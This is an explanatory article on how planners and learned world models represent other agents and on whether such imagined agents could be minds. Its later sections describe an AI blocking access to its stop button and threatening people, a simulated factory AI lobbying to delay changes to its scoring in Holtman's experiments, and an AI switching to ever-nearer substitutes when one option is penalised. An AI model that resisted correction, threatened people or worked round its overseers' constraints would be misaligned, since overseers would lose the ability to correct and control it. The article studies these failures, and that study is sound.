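# Imagined agents inside model-based planners and learned world models

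## How a planner comes to imagine other agents

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that chooses its actions by predicting their consequences and comparing them. Chess programs work this way, as do many robots, self-driving cars and language-model assistants. Most of these systems operate among other people or machines, and the best action usually depends on what those others will do. A car pulling out at a junction must predict what the oncoming driver will do, just as a chess program must predict its opponent's reply. An imagined agent is whatever represents the other party inside the planner during such a prediction. It can be as simple as a single number, and in some recent systems it is a passage of text that includes the agent's motives. Computer science and philosophy both bear on how much such a representation can contain and whether it could ever amount to someone.

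The idea behind model-based planners predates them. In 1943 Kenneth Craik, a pioneer of cybernetics, proposed that organisms carry "small-scale models" of reality in their heads, which they use to predict and evaluate what might happen. Bariach's *When AI & Human Worlds Collide* traces the idea from Craik through the robotics of the 1970s and 1980s to current research.

### Predicting before acting

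A planner makes predictions with its world model, which takes the current situation and an action and outputs the next situation, or the probabilities of several. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares it to a snow globe that the system carries inside itself. The term is now used broadly, and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, quoted in Fortune (2026), counts it among the "most overloaded terms in AI today". Bariach distinguishes internal world models, which the system uses for its own planning, from interactive ones, which generate scenes that a person can walk around in.

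*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a world model from other predictors by three features: its predictions depend on the action, it can run for many steps on its own output, and something else uses the results to make decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is less strict about the third and would count a weather emulator as a world model even with no planner attached. In both accounts, the world model only predicts, and the planner makes the decisions.

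One step of prediction is rarely enough. To look further ahead, the planner feeds the predicted situation back into the world model with another action, and repeats this for each further step. The resulting chain of predictions is one imagined future, called a rollout. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for what happened in the real environment and "rollout" for what a model generated. In the technical literature, "imagined" means only that the computer worked out a future without waiting for it to occur.

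A rollout needs actions at every step, and these often come from a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a driver's policy might be to brake at an amber light with 90% probability. A planner can use one policy to propose its own actions and another to predict those of a different agent.

Many world models compress raw images or sensor readings into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and make their predictions there. A colour picture of just 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 values, most of them irrelevant to what happens next. In one well-known system that Zidan and colleagues describe, the latent state has 32 entries. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, the researcher Yunzhu Li explains the appeal of this approach by noting that people who picture how a scene will develop do not picture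 the exact value of every pixel either. Compression matters a lot for imagined agents because the latent state can leave out anything about a person that does not help the prediction. In the game-playing system MuZero, from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the latent state need not match the true state of the game in any respect.

The planner proposes candidate plans, and the world model rolls out each one. A scoring rule then gives each rollout a number, commonly the sum of its predicted rewards, with later rewards counting for less. At a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The planner either chooses the plan with the best score or uses the scores to propose better plans and repeats the process. The planners in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) do the latter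 and score each plan only by the final latent state of its rollout.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian in a narrow corridor. It can wait, which is worth 0, or pass. If it passes and the person yields, it saves time, which is worth +4. If the person does not yield, there is a collision or a bad scare, worth −20. The robot's world model predicts an 80% chance that the person yields.

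The expected value of passing is then

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 − 4 = −0.8.

Waiting scores higher, so the robot waits, although the person would probably have stepped aside. If the probability of yielding is *p*, passing is worth 4*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 24*p* − 20. This is positive only when *p* is above about 83%. If the model's estimate had been 85%, the robot would have gone ahead.

The number 0.8 represents the pedestrian in this calculation. It includes nothing about the pedestrian's body, destination or view of the robot, but it is enough for choosing between these two actions. More information about the pedestrian could improve the decision only by changing that number.

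A single probability of yielding is no longer enough if the robot has a third action. It might first move over to the wall, which loses 1 point for the delay but makes its intention clear and raises the pedestrian's chance of yielding to 95%. Passing is then worth 24 × 0.95 − 20 − 1 = 1.8, better than either of the original options. The planner can find this plan only if the world model has a separate probability of yielding for each way of approaching. The imagined pedestrian now responds to the robot, because modeling that response lets the planner earn more points.

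Working planners for robots in crowds often use simple models of pedestrians. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) tests a wheeled robot in a simulated corridor six metres wide, with a target speed of two metres per second. Its planner uses a constant-velocity model, which predicts that each pedestrian will continue in a straight line at their current speed. The simulated pedestrians avoid one another and the robot, but the planner doesn't anticipate this.

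A robot that plans with crude stand-ins for people may stop in a dense crowd because every candidate path seems to run into somebody. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem, and *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) attributes it to short-sighted planning. One remedy is to assume that pedestrians generally cooperate, as the planner in *Finding the Easy Way Through* (2025) does. In the corridor example, this amounts to a higher *p*. The planner relied on that assumption and did not model any particular person's thoughts. In more than 6,600 simulated runs, it steered robots towards less crowded areas.

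### Where an imagined agent can sit

When a planner keeps other agents in a separate module, an engineer can typically tell which part represents them. In the corridor robot, for example, removing the pedestrian would mean deleting one number. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some of the observed history of the interaction and returns a prediction about that agent, such as its next action, its current goal or its general style (e.g. "aggressive"). The planner then uses the prediction like any other input. The classic example is fictitious play, which dates from 1951 and counts how often an opponent has taken each action. If an opponent has played rock in 60 games out of 100, the model predicts a 60% chance of rock.

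A module can also have an internal state that changes during play. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) draws this strategy as a machine with two internal states, so a planner can track a tit-for-tat opponent's state with one bit of memory.

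Learned world models often have no such module, and the agents in them are an unlabelled part of one latent state. The clearest early case is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the player has to dodge them for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps. From 10,000 episodes of random play, one neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network, with a memory of earlier frames, learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a very small controller entirely on rollouts from these networks. The system compared futures during this training, and afterwards the controller just followed the policy it had learned. It survived for about 900 steps in the imagined game and about 1,100 in the real one, where 750 counted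 as solving the task.

Neither network was given explicit information about monsters, but monsters appeared in the rollouts anyway. They shoot the fireballs, so a model that predicts fireballs has to reproduce "enemy behaviour", as Ha and Schmidhuber put it. The model could not keep track of how many monsters there were. In early experiments, the controller learned movements that stopped the monsters from firing or extinguished half-formed fireballs, neither of which is possible in the real game. With the model's randomness set very low, the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. A controller trained under those conditions survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play.

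Something in the 64 numbers and the accompanying memory played the role of a monster much of the time, and even reacted to the player in ways no real Doom monster would. But there were no clear boundaries between the representation of one monster and the next. It is fair to call this "an imagined agent" when describing its role in the rollout, but it is much less clear whether the network contained anything that should count as a single agent.

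The newest imagined agents appear in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys world models in which a language model reads a description of the situation and a candidate action, then writes what comes next, such as a web page, the output of a program, or a user's reply. An assistant with such a model could draft two answers to a customer complaint and compare the replies that the model writes for each. The survey treats the user's preferences, intentions and progress through a task as things for the model to track. *MIMESIS* (2026) presents a simulated user for training other agents. Copying what users say does not necessarily capture why they say it, so the simulator writes a private reasoning trace before each public reply. The agent being trained never sees this trace. A researcher can read the simulated user's motives there, though the written motives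 may or may not be what produced the reply.

### Five features of richness

An imagined agent can be a probability, a monster spread across 64 numbers, or a customer with private reasons. To compare agents this different, we can count how many of five features each one has, which we call its richness here. We made this list ourselves and it has no official standing. Ordinary human imagination provides an example of each feature.

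- *A state of its own.* Someone waiting for a friend's train moves the friend along the line in thought as the minutes pass.
- *Reactions to the planner's actions.* An employee who rehearses asking for a raise pictures one answer if she asks today and a different one if she waits until the big order is in.
- *Beliefs of its own.* The host of a surprise party has to remember that the guest of honour expects a quiet dinner.
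- *Goals it deliberates about.* A house buyer pictures the seller weighing the offer on the table against the chance of a better one next week.
- *Lasting states that are good or bad for it.* A son who thinks of cancelling a visit pictures his mother disappointed, and still hurt on Sunday when he rings.

Hernandez-Leal and colleagues offer a partial precedent. They sort learning algorithms into five categories of increasing sophistication: ignore the other agent's changes, forget old information about it, respond to a fixed type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, and finally theory of mind, where the algorithm models an opponent who is modelling it. Their scale ranks methods for coping with opponents who change, but it doesn't cover how things go for the opponent, which is the main moral concern.

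The features can appear in any order. The constant-velocity pedestrian has a state (a position and a speed) but doesn't react, while the pedestrian with a separate probability for each approach reacts without having a state. Tit-for-tat has both, and its state is a single bit. Beliefs and goals tend to appear in models of social situations because, as Chu and colleagues point out, what people believe about a social situation changes it. A rumour that a shop is running out of bread can empty the shelves, and a world model that doesn't represent beliefs will fail to predict the queue.

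A high count shows that a model is detailed, but does not prove that the model, or any part of it, has experiences. The tit-for-tat machine scores two out of five, and few people would worry about it. Even a simple spreadsheet would satisfy the wording of the last feature if it had a column headed "disappointment" whose value carried over from row to row and lowered the figures in the next column.

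If an imagined agent could suffer, a planner that imagined a thousand bad futures to avoid them would cause the suffering in each one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for this wrong. Could a planner ever contain an agent that can suffer, and how would anyone find out?

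## The argument that good prediction could create minds

The best-known argument that good prediction could create minds dates from December 2008. In *Nonperson Predicates*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, warned that an AI might form "models of people that are people themselves". He began with an analogy from astronomy. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions using circles moving on circles, a scheme that looked little like the real solar system. Later astronomers used gravity to calculate where each planet would be from moment to moment, accurately enough to infer Neptune's existence from oddities in the orbit of Uranus. The parts of their more accurate model also matched the parts of the solar system more closely.

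Yudkowsky expects something similar with people. To predict human behaviour as accurately as possible, an AI has to predict what people say about their own experience, as well as where they walk and what they buy. The model that does this best may reproduce the processes that lead people to say these things. A good enough model of Yudkowsky would say yes if asked whether it was conscious, for much the same reason that he does.

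A model of a person could have a mind without being the same person as the original. In *Mindcrime*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that models a man called Fred. If Fred might be unhappy, the AI may run thousands or millions of hypotheses about unhappy versions of him, and stop running each one when new evidence counts against it. If those versions are conscious, they suffer while they run, and Yudkowsky regards erasing them as murder.

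Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes mind crime, in which an AI harms beings inside its own computation. The philosopher John Danaher, writing about the book for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists mind crime as one of three ways a powerful AI could fail catastrophically. The other two harm people in the outside world. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 12* (2014) takes an example from the book in which an AI simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them. An AI might also simulate people to blackmail somebody outside, or to make outsiders unsure whether they are simulated themselves.

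In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that regulation may have to cover the private thoughts of AIs. They would let a contented digital actor play a character in pain, as human actors do. They would not allow a kind of "method acting" in which the actor runs an internal model of the character and that model suffers, even if the actor feels fine.

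### Four premises

For planners, the argument comes to this:

1. A planner that operates among people gets better results if it predicts them accurately.
2. With enough computing power, the most accurate way to predict a person is to simulate that person's thinking in detail.
3. A detailed enough simulation of a person's thinking has a mind of its own.
4. Planners run very many rollouts and discard them.

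If all four are true, a planner with enough computing power will routinely create and erase large numbers of minds while choosing what to do. Many of those minds will be in the situations the planner is trying to avoid.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical claims about which programs predict well and how planners work, so engineers can investigate them. Premise 3 is philosophical, and no measurement of predictive accuracy would settle it. The argument also depends on an unstated moral assumption that what happens to such a mind matters, even if the mind exists for only a second.

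The first premise is true up to a point. A perfect simulation of the pedestrian's childhood would not have helped the corridor robot. But accurate prediction of people is useful in more situations than one might expect. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, gives the example of reading the instructions on a toaster oven, where the reader has to work out what the writer meant.

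The case for premise 2 is strongest when computing power is unlimited. In that limit, according to Arbital, the best models of humans would "almost certainly" involve simulating many possible versions of them. The entry cites Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that runs many possible simulations of the environment and checks which ones match what has happened. No real computer could carry it out in full. The entry acknowledges that an efficient planner might work with a probability distribution over the possible states of someone's mind and never consider one exact person. But it suggests that this calculation might still include enough person-like processing to be conscious. This is a conjecture about programs nobody has written, and the entry acknowledges that we don't know how close to the limit a planner would have to come.

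Premise 3 depends on the idea that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons. Bostrom and Shulman accept this and conclude that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. Other philosophers, including John Searle, reject it. Even those who accept it need a further argument to get from emulations to predictors, because an emulation is meant to copy the brain, while a predictor copies only what improves its predictions. According to Arbital, it is almost certainly unnecessary to simulate a mind down to the neurons. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how much detail is required.

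The argument is weakest in the step from premise 2 to premise 3. Under premise 2, a model includes whatever detail is useful for prediction, but nobody has shown that this is enough detail to make a mind, as premise 3 requires. Yudkowsky's example works only if the model of him says it is conscious for the same reason he does, and a program might learn to say the words for a different reason.

A planner that compares 1,000 plans every second, with one pedestrian in each, illustrates premise 4, since it imagines 3.6 million pedestrians in an hour. Arbital points out that the number of real people sets no upper limit, because a planner can consider many possibilities for each of them, and warns of a disaster orders of magnitude larger than all human tragedy to date. Bostrom and Shulman also propose that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience as running it once, so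 on their view near-identical pedestrians would count separately. The number matters only if each pedestrian might have a mind, and 3.6 million pedestrians that are each just a position and a speed are no more worrying than one.

### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that an AI would apply to a model before running it. The test returns 0 if the model is definitely not a person and 1 if it might be. The two possible errors are treated very differently:

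| The model is in fact | Test returns 0 | Test returns 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A person | Must never happen | Correct |
| Not a person | Correct, and the AI may run it | Allowed, but the AI loses a harmless model |

Suppose a planner has three candidate models of a pedestrian. The first is the constant-velocity model, and the second looks up how often people have yielded in the past. A simple test returns 0 for both. The third simulates the pedestrian's train of thought. The test returns 1 for this model, so the planner does not use it, even though it may have been harmless. The planner could also apply several tests, and a 0 from any trustworthy one would be enough to clear a model for use.

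This scheme is appealing because it doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. Somebody who knew only that certain kinds of program are not conscious could write a useful test. Yudkowsky says that understanding half of the problem would be enough in theory, though he suspects that people cannot clear up only half of their confusion.

A test that always returns 1 would never classify a person as a nonperson, but it would also rule out every model. Arbital's *Nonperson predicate* gives a slightly more permissive version, "Rocks are okay, everything else might be a person". A useful test has to approve models good enough for the AI to do its job, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no such test.

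One obstacle is that a type of program that looks harmless can contain almost anything. Even a simulation of gravity in a solar system could in principle contain a person, because a large enough arrangement of orbiting bodies could work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. The test would therefore have to be applied to each simulation, not to the whole type in advance. It would also have to work without running the simulation, since running it could create the person the test is meant to detect.

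Yudkowsky argues that a very capable AI asked to work out the test would have to understand consciousness without simulating anyone conscious along the way. If it tried to predict what philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought, it might simulate them to do so.

According to Arbital, our inability to show that any of these models is a person gives us no grounds to conclude that a particular model is not one, and people tend to underrate possibilities they find hard to picture. Yudkowsky similarly questions the claim that a model built from abstractions and probabilities could not be conscious. It would be convenient if that were true, he writes, "but how the hell do you know that?" Labelling part of a model "abstract" does not remove it from the computation, and the parts may still interact in whatever way produces experience.

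This is a fair reply to anyone who takes the lack of proof to mean that the models are safe. But it gives no reason to think that a given model is a person, and without some limit it would also apply to thermostats. Yudkowsky does set a limit of sorts. He hopes that quick tests would show that the vast majority of models are not people, leaving only detailed models of people in doubt.

### Why a ban might produce a close substitute

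Yudkowsky thinks that if designers forbade a planner to run any model that met their definition of a person, the planner would tend to find a model just outside the definition. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains the general pattern, in which a penalty removes one option but leaves in place the goal that made it attractive. Its example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. When they penalise every listed drug, it sets out to invent a new one. When they forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying humans to do so.

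A planner that searches for accurate models of people could follow the same course. Some of the most accurate candidates may be accurate because they closely imitate human thinking. The designers' definition rules out most of these but misses a few unusual ones. The planner then picks the most accurate model left, which favors the ones the definition missed because they still imitate human thinking. The chosen model is therefore more likely to be conscious than one picked at random from those that passed. Yudkowsky adds that it might even be an ordinary forbidden model written in a disguised form.

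According to Arbital, this requires a system that searches for whatever achieves its goal, too many nearby options for the designers to check, and designers who cannot specify exactly what they want. These conditions don't hold in noughts and crosses, where a designer can ban the centre square and verify that no other square does the same job. The conditions seem more likely to hold for programs that predict humans.

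The argument also relies on premise 2. If a statistical summary of past behaviour predicts people nearly as well as a simulation of their thoughts, the summary may be the next-best model, and the ban will have worked. A close substitute for the banned simulation is most likely where detailed simulation is far more accurate than any other method.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the problem was as hard as Yudkowsky made it out to be. In a discussion attached to the Arbital entry, he suggested that a sophisticated AI could have preferences about its own reasoning, just as it has preferences about its actions. He thought even a primitive grasp of human values would lead it to avoid the worst cases, such as a literal simulation of Yudkowsky, and it could avoid doubtful cases or ask a person about them. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might have to simulate people to gain the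 understanding Christiano was assuming, and they did not settle the matter. Christiano's proposal looks sufficient for obvious cases, but it gives less protection if minds can occur in models that look nothing like people.

Arbital also suggests avoiding the search altogether by building an AI that models other agents only with a narrow class of simple programs. Such an AI would do worse at tasks that depend on understanding people, but the hope is that some important tasks do not require this.

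### The people in the planning world

Modelled people can influence a planner whether or not they are conscious. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman (2021) distinguishes the learning world, where an AI acts, from the planning world, which the AI constructs inside its computer to choose its next action. The people in the planning world are "always models of people". Holtman mentions the debate about moral obligations to them but leaves it aside to focus on how they affect the AI's behaviour.

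One of his examples is an AI that has a stop button and the goal of making paperclips. It might consider threatening to kill everyone unless they help. If its world model accurately predicts how people respond to threats, the rollouts will show that the threat works better once the AI has blocked access to the button, which gives it a reason to block access.

In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, Holtman (2020) simulates an AI that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. At first, the AI earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the sixth step, the people in this toy world decide they prefer electric cars and use a terminal to change the scoring so that the AI loses 2 points for each petrol car. In any step, the AI can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to delay the change by lobbying.

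The AI lobbied when it simply maximised its points, so Holtman added a balancing term that compensates it for exactly what it expects to lose when the scoring changes. This stopped the lobbying completely in the first set of runs.

To calculate the compensation, the AI simulates a virtual future in which it ignores the terminal and keeps building petrol cars. In the second set of runs, Holtman made the people respond to this. After three steps of unwanted petrol cars, they conclude that the system is faulty and attack the factory, which permanently disables petrol car production. The attack occurs only in the virtual future, because outside it the terminal works and the factory switches to electric cars as requested. But the imagined attack reduces the compensation, and the AI can postpone the attack by postponing the change of scoring.

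Rough arithmetic shows why that can be worthwhile. For each round of lobbying, the AI gives up one petrol car, or 2 points. Each step of delay gains it 10 points, because the factory gets 20 from petrol cars instead of 10 from electric ones. If a round delays the attack by 0.4 of a step, the AI gains 4 points for the 2 it gives up, before any discount for later rewards. In Holtman's runs, it lobbied when each round delayed the attack by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, and did not lobby at the lower or higher values he tested. At the highest values, a little lobbying inside the virtual future holds off the attack for most or all of the run, so the AI does not need to delay the real change.

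The simulated people in Holtman's factory example are extremely simple. They have a state and react to what the factory builds, which gives them two of the five features of richness, the same as tit-for-tat. Holtman describes them as drawing a conclusion about a fault, but the simulation needs only a rule for when they attack. He also considers editing an AI's planning world to give the imagined humans powerful weapons, so that the AI would be less willing to start a fight with real humans. He warns that stronger imagined humans might make an AI like the one in the factory more dangerous.

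## The argument that imagined agents are thin, or are no one at all

Yudkowsky's argument is about a planner that predicts people as accurately as possible. But a planner only has to choose good actions, and it can often do so with predictions that get most things about a person wrong. On this view imagined agents are thin, because details that would not change a decision don't help the planner choose. A separate, philosophical objection is that a simulated person is not a person, however detailed the simulation. A critic can accept either objection without the other. Searle's view that no program has a mind just by running applies even if imagined agents are detailed. Someone who thinks programs can be conscious may still doubt that a robot's imagined pedestrian is detailed enough to be conscious.

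### Models that only get the values right

The exact version of the first view comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the standard way to evaluate a policy. Suppose a function *v* already gives every situation a rough score. The planner can improve the score of a situation *s* by looking one step ahead. It adds the reward *r* for the policy's next action to the discounted score of the next situation *s*′, and averages over everything that might happen:

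*Tv*(*s*) = average of [*r* + *γ* × *v*(*s*′)]

Here *γ* is the discount. Repeating the calculation many times turns any starting scores into the policy's true values, which are the average total discounted rewards it earns from each situation. The world model supplies only the rewards and probabilities for that average.

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same *Tv*(*s*) for every policy and function in those sets and for every situation. They can differ in any other way.

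The corridor robot shows how much freedom this leaves. Passing was worth −0.8 on average, since the person might or might not yield. A different model might predict with certainty a third outcome worth −0.8, such as an awkward shuffle against the wall. Even if the shuffle never happens in reality, one step of evaluation gives the same value, so the robot still waits.

Adding policies or functions makes the test harder to pass. If the test includes every possible policy and function, only a perfect model of the environment passes. Grimm and colleagues also calculate how quickly the set of passing models shrinks when the rewards are known. In a world with 10 situations and 2 actions, a model's probabilities have 180 degrees of freedom. Two suitably independent policies and five independent functions leave at most 100 of these, and ten functions leave none.

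Real models have limited capacity, so it matters how that capacity is used. In small tasks, such as navigating four connected rooms, Grimm and colleagues trained some models to predict the next situation and others to give the right one-step evaluations. The models trained on evaluations led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

### An opponent's mood

Suppose a planner faces an opponent who is calm on half his turns and angry on the rest. The planner can advance, which gains 10 points if he doesn't attack and loses 10 if he does, or guard, which always gains 1.

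In one version of the game, the opponent's mood affects only his facial expression. He attacks half the time whether he is smiling or scowling, so advancing is worth 0 and guarding is always better. The planner can delete his mood from the model and play just as well.

In another version, the opponent attacks 30% of the time when he is calm and 70% when he is angry. Advancing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 points against a calm opponent and −4 against an angry one. A planner that tracks his mood advances when he is calm and guards when he is angry, for an average of (4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2.5 points a turn. A planner that ignores his mood uses the average attack chance of 50%, so it always guards and earns 1 point a turn. Tracking his mood adds 1.5 points a turn, so a good model has to include it.

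The model needs only one bit to represent the opponent's mood, 0 for calm and 1 for angry. The real opponent's anger may involve a tight chest, the memory of an insult and a wish to get even, but these affect the planner only through the chance of an attack. If an engineer renamed the bit "raining", the planner would make the same choices, so the calculation doesn't require the model to contain a feeling.

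Modeling a more complicated opponent would take more than one bit. If he gets angrier each time he loses a piece and calms down over three quiet turns, the model needs a counter. If he bluffs when he thinks the planner expects an attack, the model may also need to represent what he believes. The thin view therefore sets no fixed limit on how rich an imagined agent can be. It predicts that the agent will be as rich as the planner's decisions require, which is not very rich in many games and corridors.

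### How wrong a model can be

The one-step test is awkward if the set of functions contains every possible function, because one of them scores a scowl as 1 and a smile as 0. A model can give the right result for this function only by predicting the scowl, even in the version of the game where scowls make no difference.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) replaces the one-step test with a looser one. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same true values in the model as in the environment. Arbitrary scoring functions no longer matter. If part of the situation doesn't affect the value of any policy in the set, the model can make that part behave in any way. For example, if the policies ignore the opponent's face, the model could have him scowl and smile at random.

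Many such models remain even when the set contains every policy, and Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any of them is also a best policy in the real environment. One model they sampled for the four-rooms task contains many diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, but every policy still has the correct value in that model because the errors cancel out.

This proof doesn't quite cover the mood example. The value of guarding only when the opponent scowls depends on his future scowls, so a model that is correct for every policy can't treat them as random. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) prove a more direct result in *Not All Errors Matter*. If the planner uses only the features relevant to its task, two models that agree on those features lead to identical behaviour, however badly either predicts the rest.

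Wang and colleagues used a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each situation, but only six matter to the task. With a perfect model, the planner succeeded 97% of the time. When they added errors to the six irrelevant numbers, the planner still succeeded 97% of the time. Another model's total error was within 1% of that model's, but most of the error was in the relevant numbers, and success fell to 37%.

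One of the irrelevant numbers represents a colour that stays fixed throughout each attempt. In a second task, the colour decides which of two goals is safe to enter, and a model that gets it wrong can send the agent into the hazard. The opponent's mood is likewise useless to the planner in one game and essential in another, so a planner built for many tasks can discard fewer details than one built for a single task.

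Value equivalence is also relevant to working systems. *VPFlow* (2026) describes a planner that treats two predicted situations as equivalent if its value function rates them equally for the current goal. For MuZero, Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, reducing its training error also reduces an upper limit on its proper value equivalence error. But this result covers only the policy that MuZero is currently following, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same situation). Researchers would need to measure what a trained MuZero represents.

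The theorems show that a planner can do well with a thin model, but they don't rule out a detailed one. A perfect model is also value equivalent, and so is one that gives every pedestrian a detailed inner life, as long as the values come out right. The case for thinness depends on limited capacity and on training that rewards useful predictions. It is weaker for a model trained to reproduce everything it observes, including details like a scowl that may not affect the score. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom networks, for example, learned to compress entire frames.

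### Whether a simulated mind is a mind

The best-known case against minds in programs is a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980). Searle imagines himself locked in a room with rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules so well that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything that a computer running the program would do, Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

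One reply that Searle considers comes close to the case of an imagined person. Suppose the program copies the sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He adds that the man could in principle memorise the system and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. This imagined speaker would be far more detailed than anything in a robot's rollout, but Searle would still say that nobody there understands Chinese.

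Searle thinks the mistake is to confuse simulation with duplication. A simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and he sees no reason to treat simulated understanding, pain or love differently. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards the brain as a machine. In his view, an artificial machine could think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but a program alone does not supply them.

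The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that simulating a process is guaranteed to produce the real thing only if the process is itself a computation. Rain and digestion are not computations, because they depend partly on water and food. As he puts it, "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Simulating the brain would therefore guarantee consciousness only if computation is enough for consciousness.

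Seth gives several reasons to doubt that it is. Software can move between computers unchanged, but the brain has no similar division between what it does and what it is made of. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals by diffusing freely through cell membranes, so an artificial replacement would have to detect it in an impractically large number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. If so, firing helps keep the cell alive as well as sending signals.

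Seth develops this into a version of biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He suggests that emotions feel good or bad because they are tied to how the brain regulates the body. Living cells constantly rebuild themselves and can fail to do so, while a computer does not make its own parts. If he is right, the pedestrian in a rollout has nothing at stake, however accurately the planner predicts a flinch. Seth presents this as a reason to doubt that machines can be conscious and does not claim to have proved it impossible.

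In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes the general approach of biological naturalism but thinks Seth's attempt to base it on the brain's predictions is "probably a wrong turn". Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If a machine could have them, biological naturalism would not rule out conscious machines.

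In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner reaches a similar conclusion without relying on biology. He argues that computation is a description of a physical process, and that an experiencing being has to divide the process into meaningful symbols before the description applies. On this account, the corridor robot's 0.8 stands for a pedestrian only because somebody reads it that way. An obvious objection is that the robot stops even if nobody interprets the number. Lerchner can reply that voltages stop the wheels and that calling them "0.8" adds nothing physical. But then he has to explain why the same reply doesn't apply to descriptions of neurons.

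### The functionalist answer

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organised and not on its material. Bostrom and Shulman share this view and think that consciousness is possible in copies of brains and also in some AIs with quite different designs.

In a standard argument for this view, a person's neurons are replaced one at a time with silicon parts. Each part responds to every input exactly as the original neuron did, so the person behaves normally throughout. It seems odd that experience could fade while the person keeps describing it as vividly as ever, so functionalists conclude that it would remain. Seth cites the philosopher Ned Block's objection that the argument assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, it would change as the neurons were replaced, and the person might not notice. Seth also doubts that silicon parts could match living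 neurons so exactly.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to a copy that preserves what every neuron does, while the imagined opponent contains just one bit of information about a man's mood.

Functionalists reply to the storm comparison that some simulations do what they simulate. *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of a simulated calculator, which really adds and multiplies. Seth already accepts this for computational processes. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like addition or rain, and neither the calculator nor the storm comparison can settle it.

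Some people object that a simulated storm would feel wet to somebody inside the simulation. This is the possibility that matters for imagined agents, since the worry is about harm to them rather than to the programmer. Seth correctly replies that the objection assumes computation can produce experience. But the floor around a computer staying dry while it simulates rain is not evidence against that assumption. It shows that simulated rain doesn't affect people outside the simulation, but not whether there is anybody inside for it to affect.

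### Where the views part

The views differ on how much planners model now, whether more capable planners will model more, and whether a modelled agent is someone apart from the system that models it.

Researchers can investigate how much current planners model by examining them. If the imagined agents are mostly speeds, probabilities and single bits, people with very different theories could agree that nobody is there. Searle would say so because these are only programs. Bostrom and Shulman could say so because they think significant consciousness requires significant computation and complexity, though they note that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple systems are conscious to some degree. They add that those theories or readings could be wrong. The disagreement between Searle and the functionalists would matter in practice if planners contained agents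 that held beliefs, deliberated and had lasting states that were good or bad for them.

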